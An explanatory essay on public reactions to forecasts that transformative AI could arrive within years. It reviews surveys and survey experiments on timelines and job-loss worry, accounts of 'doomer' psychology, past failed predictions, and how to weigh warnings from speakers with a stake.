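# Why people dismiss the claim that advanced AI could arrive within years, or accept it without thinking through the consequences

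## What happens when people are told that AI could transform the world within years?

Some AI developers and forecasters think that AI could match or outdo people at most intellectual work within a few years. Others who follow the field expect this decades later. People who take the short forecast seriously often complain that others disbelieve it, agree with it but change nothing, or turn to some smaller question. There are many psychological explanations for these reactions, but less evidence that they are correct. The answer also depends partly on how good the forecast is, because if it is weak, denial isn't needed to explain why people doubt it.

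The following invented conversation illustrates these reactions. At a family dinner, Maria, a programmer, says that AI may be able to do nearly all office work within three years, and that life could then change as much as it did in the industrial revolution. Her brother Tom laughs and says he heard similar claims about self-driving cars, yet he still had to drive himself to dinner. Her cousin Ana thinks Maria is probably right and admits that the thought sometimes keeps her awake, but on Monday she enrols in a four-year accounting course as planned. Maria's father asks whether data centres really use as much water as the newspaper claims, and the family discusses that for the rest of the main course.

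Tom, Ana and Maria's father need different explanations, even if all three seem to be avoiding the same unpleasant thought. Tom has made a judgement about the world, possibly a sound one, and explaining it requires knowing what he has read and how he weighs it. Ana accepts the claim, so a theory about why people reject frightening claims can't explain her response. A researcher would have to explain the gap between her belief and her plans. That gap may be small, since accounting may be as good a choice as any if nobody can tell her which training will still pay in 2030. Maria's father has not told anyone what he believes. He may be steering away from the subject, or he may simply care about water. A survey of beliefs could help explain Tom's response, but a researcher would have to look at savings, career choices or votes to study responses like Ana's, and at records of real conversations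 to study responses like the father's.

### What the forecasts are about

Maria's remark mixes a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about its effects, which are usually described with separate terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field.

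NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, a report on a public discussion with the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, notes that there is no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence. Turner calls AI capabilities "spiky". He considers current systems already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics, but thinks they still fall short in aspects of common sense. He nevertheless thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

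A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, and a short timeline is one measured in years rather than decades. The level matters as much as the date, because two people arguing about "2028" may mean different events without noticing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six end points that people may have in mind, including the first system with certain abilities, an effect in the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

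### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

The shortest forecasts of late 2026 rely heavily on one report. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

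Days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Roughly, they mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both AI and human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the shortest timeline had put even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz thinks the revision is in the right direction, but he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under half and worries that some people are overreacting.

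Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He defines AGI fairly strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, one that could work out general relativity from only the knowledge of 1911. He says the remaining problems include memory and the ability to keep learning from experience. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public pay attention, so a sceptic may reasonably discount it.

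Other forecasts put AGI much later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on how to score such predictions, compares the annual *State of AI Report* with a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. For the panel, AGI must outperform professionals in the top tenth of their field across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

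The clearest example of how much the wording matters is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes. The 1,580 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the date for a 50 percent chance that every occupation could be automated. AI Impacts cannot explain the 56-year gap. In 2016, the date for the question about tasks was 2061. The survey is also limited because only one in ten of those invited replied, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, and the answers date from December 2024.

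There is evidence for both ends of this range. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, so outsiders cannot check the doubling, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, with richer data and a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Recent gains have also depended on huge investments of money and computing power that may not continue. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050. Still, while informed people share Tom's doubts about Maria's estimate of three years, he ignores a lot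 of evidence when he laughs at her.

### Who has described the reactions

Most writing about these reactions concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This is a separate claim from the claim that AI could transform the world within years, and people can accept the second without the first. In *Nobody's Thinking Enough About AI*, an essay from early 2025, Loeber expects AGI within years and complains that almost nobody thinks ahead about it, but adds, "I'm not an AI Safety guy. I think AI will be fine." Since people who reject the extinction claim may still accept the timeline, their reactions to existential risk are only indirect evidence of how they react to the timeline.

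The fullest account is a dialogue from late 2023, *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, between Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety, and Joep Meindertsma, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI. Both men call themselves doomers, meaning they think AI may well end in catastrophe. When Ivanov asked technically trained acquaintances about the risk, most told him it was fear-mongering and that everything was under control. His mother said she wanted to believe he was wrong. A friend of his opened an online school for junior programmers when Ivanov thought AI was about to take their jobs. Meindertsma keeps meeting people who agree with him but "don't want to dive too much into this" because it sounds so bad.

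Ivanov and Meindertsma's explanations of these reactions are interpretations. Ivanov takes the school as a sign that people do not grasp what is going on, but he does not report asking his friend what she expected. His mother probably did have the wish her answer suggests, but the answer is poor evidence that the wish formed her opinion. Meindertsma attributes the resistance to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs, and to powerlessness, because people who are not politicians, lobbyists or researchers see nothing useful to do. He also recalls an idea from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that people work through layers of "cope", first denying that superintelligence will ever come and then denying that it will come soon. This scheme treats every objection to a short timeline as a symptom of cope, even if the objection is correct.

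Meindertsma and Ivanov are more convincing when they describe their own experience. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for years without fear, and had decided not to work on it. Then he saw GPT-4, made himself picture how things could go wrong in his own life, and cried every few days for about two months. So even people who know the arguments well can be in Ana's state. Ivanov, whose timeline was then about two years, admits he had a strong incentive to tell outsiders ten years so they wouldn't think he was crazy. Some listeners who seem unmoved may therefore have heard a milder claim than the speaker believes.

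Ivanov proposes five psychological reasons why people dismiss existential risk from AI, and illustrates each with an invented character. A manager at a technology company depends on AI for his career and his daughter's education. A scientist learned in childhood to cope with distress by denying its cause. A young researcher skips her slides on extinction after two confident speakers have reassured the room. A podcast host cannot picture how the disaster would happen, and a software developer dismisses worried people as overwrought activists. Ivanov acknowledges that there are also rational arguments against the risk but sets them aside. His characters illustrate his guesses but are not evidence for them. One reader replied with a real experience that was the opposite of the podcast host's. This reader found the arguments fairly convincing, but the conclusion sounded silly because it called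 up a very clear picture from science fiction.

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* makes the broadest claims. It says that most people first respond with "ridicule, denial and disbelief", and that most of those who do learn about the risk carry on with their days as before. PauseAI gives no figures for either claim. It attributes these reactions to cognitive dissonance and to normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate the possibility of disaster and expect life to go on as usual, citing, for example, office workers who shut down their computers before leaving the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Those workers were inside a burning building, though, which is a different situation from hearing a disputed forecast. PauseAI concedes that many people have predicted the end of the world and that all of them have been wrong so far, which is a good reason to doubt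 the claim at first.

The best evidence that people avoid the idea because it is uncomfortable is a remark by Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he told an interviewer. He suspected the same of his colleagues, because it is hard to accept that decades of one's own work might be dangerous. But Bengio was explaining himself in hindsight, after he had become worried about AI, and his motive would not explain why people who don't build AI avoid the idea.

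The same limit applies to Andrew Critch, a researcher who cut a passage on psychology from a 2018 draft about AI and human survival and later published it. Critch's *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* names five biases, which he chose because the experiments behind them had held up when others repeated them:

- the illusion of control
- insensitivity to the scale of a harm
- escalating commitment to a failing project
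- growing fond of whatever is familiar
- optimism about one's own risks

Critch cites a meta-analysis of 208 experiments on the effect of familiarity. But he is making his own inference when he extends those findings to AI, and he applies it to developers who must judge whether their system is safe, not to the public. He also allows that insensitivity to scale could make people overestimate a risk. At first hand, he saw only that academics in 2018 would agree to almost no mention of extinction risk from AI, for fear of looking weird, and that one prospective co-author asked him to take the psychology out.

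These accounts are not fully independent. Ivanov wrote or co-wrote two of them, and Meindertsma helped found the group that published a third, which ends by inviting readers to join. All the writers already accept the risk, and they describe the people they happened to talk to. None of them recorded how many listeners reacted differently, or compared people who heard a short timeline with people who heard a long one, as a later experiment did. Meindertsma and Ivanov acknowledge part of this when they write that two sceptics discussing the delusions of doomers would probably find plenty.

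More recently, Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* calls "AI denial" a problem of the political left and accuses the people who should be raising the alarm of ignoring the issue. Loeber describes programmers who try an AI coding tool, remark that it is not as good as they are, and refuse to consider how much it could improve in three more years. He calls this "willful cope", though a programmer who says this may only be describing the tool's current limits.

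Almost all of this evidence is about people like Tom and Ana, and there is little about people like Maria's father. Ivanov's software developer would rather discuss misinformation and the power of AI companies. PauseAI mentions listeners who immediately ask why nobody can add a stop button, or who decide that the companies are stirring up fear to raise money. Whether people could switch off a dangerous system is close to the centre of the dispute.

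## Do shorter timelines change what people believe or want?

Suppose Maria had told some of her relatives that AI would take over office work by 2026 and the others that it would take until 2060. If the first group then seemed more worried, she couldn't conclude that the date was the cause, because she might have given the earlier date to the more nervous relatives. A survey experiment avoids this problem by having a computer randomly assign each respondent to one of several texts, or usually, for some people, to a control group that doesn't get the message. In a large sample, each group will contain about the same share of programmers, pessimists and people who have just lost a job. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text is the likely reason.

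This kind of experiment measures how much a text changes people's answers, not how worried they were beforehand. A text may have no effect because readers are calm, or because they were already as worried as they were going to get.

### What happened when only the date changed

In March 2024 two political scientists, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, tested the effect of timelines by assigning 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text saying experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different arrival date for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated,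 how sure they were, and how much they worried about losing work, according to UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They also rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory. As *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* explains, the theory is that people think more abstractly about things that seem unlikely, distant in time or space, or removed from themselves. A forecast for 2026 should therefore make people picture something more concrete than a forecast for 2060 does, perhaps their own empty desk. But the theory is about how people picture an event. Predicting that a more concrete picture will worry them more requires a further assumption, and predicting that worry will lead them to support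 a policy requires another.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Menon and Zhang also compared all three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, with the control group. The forecast readers were more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy preferences were no different.

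The press release describes the effect on worry in two different ways. According to one passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but according to another, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased their worry. The abstract contradicts the first passage and is compatible with the second. The first passage may be a garbled version of the combined result, which was that people who read any forecast were somewhat more concerned than people who read none.

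Even so, the 2060 result doesn't mean that a distant date frightens people more than a near one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 members. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, two such groups would differ by up to 5.6 percentage points by chance in 95 out of 100 repetitions. A 6-point rise in the 2060 group would then be significant and a 5-point rise in the 2026 group would not, though they are nearly the same. Combining the three forecast groups reduces the margin to about 4.6 points, so a combined effect can be significant even if most of the separate effects aren't. The exact margins would be different for a scale of worry, but the same caution applies. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible.

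According to UC Merced, people who had read about the rapid development of generative AI predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang call the public's beliefs "stubborn".

This makes the experiment a weak test of whether a short timeline changes which policies people want. The text would first have to convince people that AI is coming soon, and this belief would then have to make them want retraining or a basic income. The text hardly achieved the first step. Someone who finds the 2026 date absurd has no reason to change their mind about a basic income after reading the text. The doubters were also right about that date, since 2026 is nearly over and AI has not replaced teachers and nurses on any large scale.

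The experiment does show that a near date, attributed to experts in a short text, is not enough to alarm people or win them over to a policy. Maria could take this as a warning not to expect much from "within three years" as an argument. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if people heard the same forecast every week, or from someone they trust. Each person answered in one survey wave, so Menon and Zhang could not see whether anyone's views changed later. They also asked about jobs, and a person who isn't worried about work may still worry about other effects of AI. Their respondents answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, so there was less evidence for a short timeline at the time.

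Support for some of the policies may also have been high before anyone read a text, leaving less room for it to rise. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that the general public supported retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 401 members of the public in their study answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so their answers are only weak evidence of opinion in March 2024.

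### What happened when the message was about harm

People's views on AI policy can move after they read a few paragraphs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They had preregistered the experiment, meaning that they put their plan on record in advance, although their discussion paper has not been through peer review. About 3,300 respondents formed a control group. The others read a statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of automation and AI:

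- The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic politician expected fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced politician called the future uncertain, mentioned both kinds of effect and promised both kinds of policy.

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effect of the pessimistic statement on this question ranged from 10.8 points in Italy to 2.7 in Germany, where it could have been due to chance, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all three countries.

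Battiston and colleagues' message about whether AI will do harm changed opinion on a general question, while Menon and Zhang's message about when AI will arrive did not change opinion on particular policies. The topic of the message may not be the only reason for the difference. Battiston and colleagues had a much larger sample, which can reveal smaller effects, and the politicians in their study recommended a policy as well as describing a problem. Their results on particular policies were less clear. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. But some answers did follow the message. For example, readers of the pessimistic statement were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to favour a tax on robots.

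Surprisingly, an optimistic speech and a pessimistic one pushed people towards the same policies. One explanation is that any text on the subject makes people think about AI and jobs, which itself affects their views. This could also explain Menon and Zhang's combined result, in which people who read a forecast became more concerned but the forecast's date made little difference.

Some people in these experiments will also have skimmed the text. Battiston and colleagues made respondents answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and the effects were about twice as large among those who made fewer than three mistakes as in the full sample. Careful readers may differ from careless ones in other ways, but a short text probably has less effect in a survey than it would on someone who pays attention.

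About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey, and the groups no longer differed on whether politicians should intervene or on any particular policy. A lot had happened in the meantime, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. In the first survey, the statements had changed how much political intervention people wanted, but none significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years.

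### How far the public's timelines depend on the question

The public's apparent beliefs about AI timelines change enormously with the question asked, so firm existing beliefs probably don't explain why Menon and Zhang's dates had little effect.

Respondents to the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey gave very short timelines. For one part of it, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, reports that respondents received no definitions of AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence before forecasting when each would exist. Anthis and colleagues kept definitions to a minimum throughout the survey, partly to make it less tiring and partly to capture what people themselves understood by the words.

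A survey in Sweden found almost the opposite. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 replies between June and October 2024. They described each development in a phrase and asked whether AI would lead to it. Only people who thought it would were then asked when it would happen.

The most precise question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, concerned AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public made forecasts for the paper in the spring of 2026.

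| Survey of the public | What the question was about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | AGI, with no definition | Median of 2 years |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | Superintelligence, with no definition | Median of 5 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% never, 13% within ten years |
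| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 66% never, about 10% within ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Median of 2037 |

Americans and Swedes probably disagree less about AI than these results suggest, because the survey questions were worded differently. An American who thought ChatGPT was already fairly general could reasonably say that AGI was two years away, and a Swede who pictured robots working as plumbers, midwives and priests could reasonably say that AI would never do every job, even if both had much the same expectations about AI. The wording can't explain every difference, since the surveys also took place in different countries and years and recruited people in different ways.

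The Swedish "never" may also be less definite than it looks. Respondents had to choose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", and the researchers counted the second answer as "never". People who had no idea, or who meant "not in my lifetime", could not say so. Fors Connolly and colleagues also warn that asking about jobs may have made people more sceptical. They point out that AI researchers gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 edition of the AI Impacts survey.

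It can even reverse the comparison between the public and experts. In 2023 the public expected AGI well before users of the forecasting site Metaculus did, who at the end of that year predicted 2032. On the software question in 2026, the public gave a much later date than the median expert, who said 2030, and the median superforecaster, who said 2028. The three groups nearly agreed about the immediate future, though, all forecasting that the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026 would be between 3 and 3.5 hours.

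People who reject the claim that AGI will arrive soon may still expect large changes soon. In the Swedish survey, 41 percent thought AI would cause a very large increase in unemployment, and 28 percent expected this within ten years. That is twice the share who expected machines to do every job by then. A researcher who asked only about AGI would classify some of these people as sceptics.

These surveys suggest two opposite reasons why Menon and Zhang's dates had so little effect. Some people may already have thought AGI was two years away, so a forecast of 2026 was not new to them, and others may not have believed it because they thought machines would never do every job.

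### Are people unworried, or worried without acting?

Menon and Zhang's experiment compared four groups, and its null result would have been the same whether all four were equally worried or all were calm. It therefore doesn't support UC Merced's headline that people don't worry about losing jobs to AI. Surveys that ask people directly about this find quite a lot of worry.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 people in the United States in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers to estimate the probability of losing their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20 percent. It was 25 percent among people who used generative AI at work and 18 percent among people who didn't, though the researchers asked the second group only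 in March 2026.

About half of US workers saw little risk of losing their jobs and a smaller number saw a high risk, so the average estimate does not describe a typical worker. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, as did 40 percent of those who used it. A tenth of the AI users thought they were more likely than not to lose their jobs.

The question's wording may also have inflated the average. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 percent, or roughly 24 percent over two years if the risk stays the same. If the average is accurate, AI alone would account for most of that risk. Workers may have become more frightened by 2026, or they may give higher numbers when a question names a specific threat.

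It is too early to say whether the fear is justified. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that are more and less exposed to generative AI, and found no statistically significant fall in job postings or rise in layoffs in the more exposed ones. They did find a significant fall in postings when they measured exposure largely by where people already use AI, but they distrust that result because companies already cutting costs may be the first to adopt AI. Their data on layoffs end in 2025, while the workers were forecasting as far ahead as March 2028, so the workers could still be right.

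People also rated their risk 3.2 points higher for every additional ten hours a week they used AI at work, even when Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupation and with similar backgrounds. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming and less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn from experience what AI could take over, but it may also be that people who fear for their jobs practise more with AI. If the researchers' explanation is right, watching AI do their own work affects people more than reading a predicted date for advanced AI.

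People seem to be more worried about jobs in general than about their own. In the control group of the three-country experiment, who had read no statement, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Other surveys report stronger concern, but their results are less reliable. In the AIMS survey, 72 percent agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world, and 48 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Respondents did not have to rank AI against other concerns, such as the price of food or a war. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The Sentience Institute reports that 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the question asked about opposing it, 37 percent said they did.

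Only Battiston and colleagues measured behavior. They offered respondents three real petitions on Change.org, one for each politician's position. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one, and about 3 percent of the sample signed. The procedure widened this gap, because the link to the website appeared only at the end of the survey, when people were about to leave. The polling company did not allow it any earlier. Signing publicly is also a bigger step than ticking a box in an anonymous survey.

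The politicians' statements did not make people more willing overall to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced the share who said they would sign by 3 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement increased willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, but the researchers looked at many subgroups, so this result may be due to chance.

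In the second survey, half of the respondents said they had become politically active on automation or AI or would in future, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. That share may be too high, because the respondents had agreed to answer more questions on the subject and it is easy to say you intend to talk to people. But a count of signatures would miss these conversations.

On this evidence, many people are worried but do little about it. Others have little reason to act on their own account, since about half of US workers see almost no risk to their own job from generative AI in the next two years. Those who are worried and want the government to do something have few ways to act on it. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation hardly featured in the main parties' latest election programmes or in their leaders' Facebook posts, so even voters who cared a great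 deal about the issue would have found it hard to vote on it.

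## When is it reasonable to dismiss the claim?

Suppose a psychologist could show that Tom laughed at his sister's forecast because it frightened him. That would explain his laughter, but it would not show whether AI will be able to do nearly all office work within three years. Philosophers call judging a belief true or false by how someone came to hold it the genetic fallacy.

Knowing where a belief came from can still be useful. If Tom would have laughed whether or not Maria was right, his laughter is no evidence about AI, and the rest of the family shouldn't count it for or against her.

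People on both sides of the argument explain each other's beliefs in this way. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to a well-known essay that expects AI to change society slowly, attributes the essay's continued popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), a columnist attributes warnings from AI company employees partly to marketing and the pleasure of believing that humanity's fate depends on one's own work. Both may be right about the motives, but the motives don't affect whether the forecasts are accurate. Anyone who wants to know whether Tom has a point needs to look at the reasons for doubt.

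### Missed dates and failed prophecies

Tom's remark about self-driving cars is one of those reasons, because AI researchers have been predicting progress too early since the 1950s. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but six months later it was not.

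However, a late forecast can still come true. A large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents that write code for them, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026). Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though Tom has yet to be picked up by one. The record is a good reason to add years to Maria's forecast. If Tom tripled her figure, he would expect the change in nine years, probably well before Ana retires.

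Predictions of catastrophe have a worse record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things people expected to destroy civilisation. Doyle (2026) recalls an ecology professor who predicted that no humans would be left by 2026, and thinks that people who have heard enough such predictions will instinctively dismiss warnings about AI.

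This record is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to write it down. Some of the fears were also partly right. After the First World War, people across the West expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. They were right about the weapons, and a few foresaw the bombing of cities. The fear also led to a disarmament movement that achieved a treaty limiting warships, so some warnings may not come true because people act on them. Maria's prediction was about AI doing office work, not the end of the world, so people will be able to check whether it comes true.

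### What a warning is worth when the speaker has a stake

Company leaders can gain investors, recruits and attention if people believe their technology is about to change everything. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) criticises journalists for assuming that the people who build AI must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only say "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton told the programme that a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

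A listener can allow for a speaker's interests without deciding that the speaker is lying. The listener can apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, by asking how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work within three years. The head of an AI company would say "soon" with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.6 if it were not, because saying "soon" is good for business. An independent evaluator, who is more cautious, would say "soon" with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were not. Now suppose there are 1,000 claims that seem as likely to the listener as this one, of which 50 are true and 950 are false.

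| Who says "soon" | When the claim is true | When the claim is false | Chance that it is true, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 45 times out of 50 | 570 times out of 950 | 45 out of 615, about 7% |
| Independent evaluator | 30 times out of 50 | 95 times out of 950 | 30 out of 125, 24% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (probability of the warning if true ÷ probability if false)

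A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The company head's ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 19. The evaluator's ratio is 6, which raises them to 6 to 19. Her statement is stronger evidence because she rarely says "soon" when it is false, even though she is also less likely than he is to say it when it is true. If the listener hears both say "soon", and neither has influenced the other, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability rises to about 32 percent.

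If ten company heads all said "soon" and their judgements were independent, their agreement would raise the listener's confidence in the claim from 5 percent to 75 percent. But they compete for the same investors and watch the same test results, so their ten warnings may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

On these numbers, a listener can rationally hear a famous executive predict AGI and hardly change their mind. The executive's interests make his warning weaker evidence for the claim, but not evidence against it, so the listener shouldn't end up below 5 percent by reasoning "he would say that, so it must be false". His silence would be stronger evidence than his warning. If he didn't say "soon" despite having every reason to, the probability would fall to about 1 percent.

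People who start with different probabilities can also hear the same warning, reason correctly and still disagree. Someone who began at 0.1 percent would only reach 0.6 percent after hearing the evaluator. The listener who has reached 24 percent still thinks the claim is probably false, although a chance of about one in four is too high to ignore when choosing a career.

Real speakers are harder to classify. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) lists researchers who left AI companies over safety, including Hinton (Google, 2023), Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) and Jacob Coxon (Anthropic, September 2026). Someone who resigns is probably not trying to promote the company, so their warning deserves more weight than an executive's. The warning may still bring them attention, and a sincere person can be wrong. The Defector columnist objects that most of the insiders who express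 these fears keep working at the companies. METR's researchers are closer to the evaluator in the example, although Anthropic redacted some of their data.

### Why capable AI might change life slowly

A person can accept that AI will become very capable and still doubt that it will transform society within years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades.

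Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products that companies build with it. People and firms then have to adopt those products, and firms, social norms and laws may have to change too. Each stage takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, which also meant organising, hiring and training workers differently.

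They see the same pattern in generative AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults were using it, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help doctors detect cases they haven't noticed.

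In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly, and that they are not AI sceptics. They were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because the release had little to do with their argument. If they are right, Maria could be right about what AI will be able to do in three years but wrong about how much life will have changed.

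The argument is stronger for hospitals than for software. Programmers could hand work to AI agents without rebuilding a factory, and many have changed how they work within a few years. The figure for working hours is also two years old. A bigger difficulty is that a capable AI, unlike electricity, might help companies install it by writing the software that connects it to their systems and training their staff to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and testing a drug or an economic policy takes time however clever the tester is. So the disagreement is about how many of these obstacles a more capable AI could get round, and past technologies can't settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are more likely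 to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

### Refusing to act on arguments one cannot assess

Most people cannot check Maria's case or Narayanan and Kapoor's. In his 2013 post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described one way of dealing with this. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought that Venus had been a comet. Alexander found him obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other fringe authors. They were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but they could not all be right, because Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

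If false arguments in some field convince a person as often as true ones do, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. The ratio used in the earlier example is then 1, so the probability doesn't change. Alexander thinks most people are right to reason this way nearly all the time, since otherwise any politician or swindler with a clever argument could talk them into anything. But he admits that only people who don't reason this way can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

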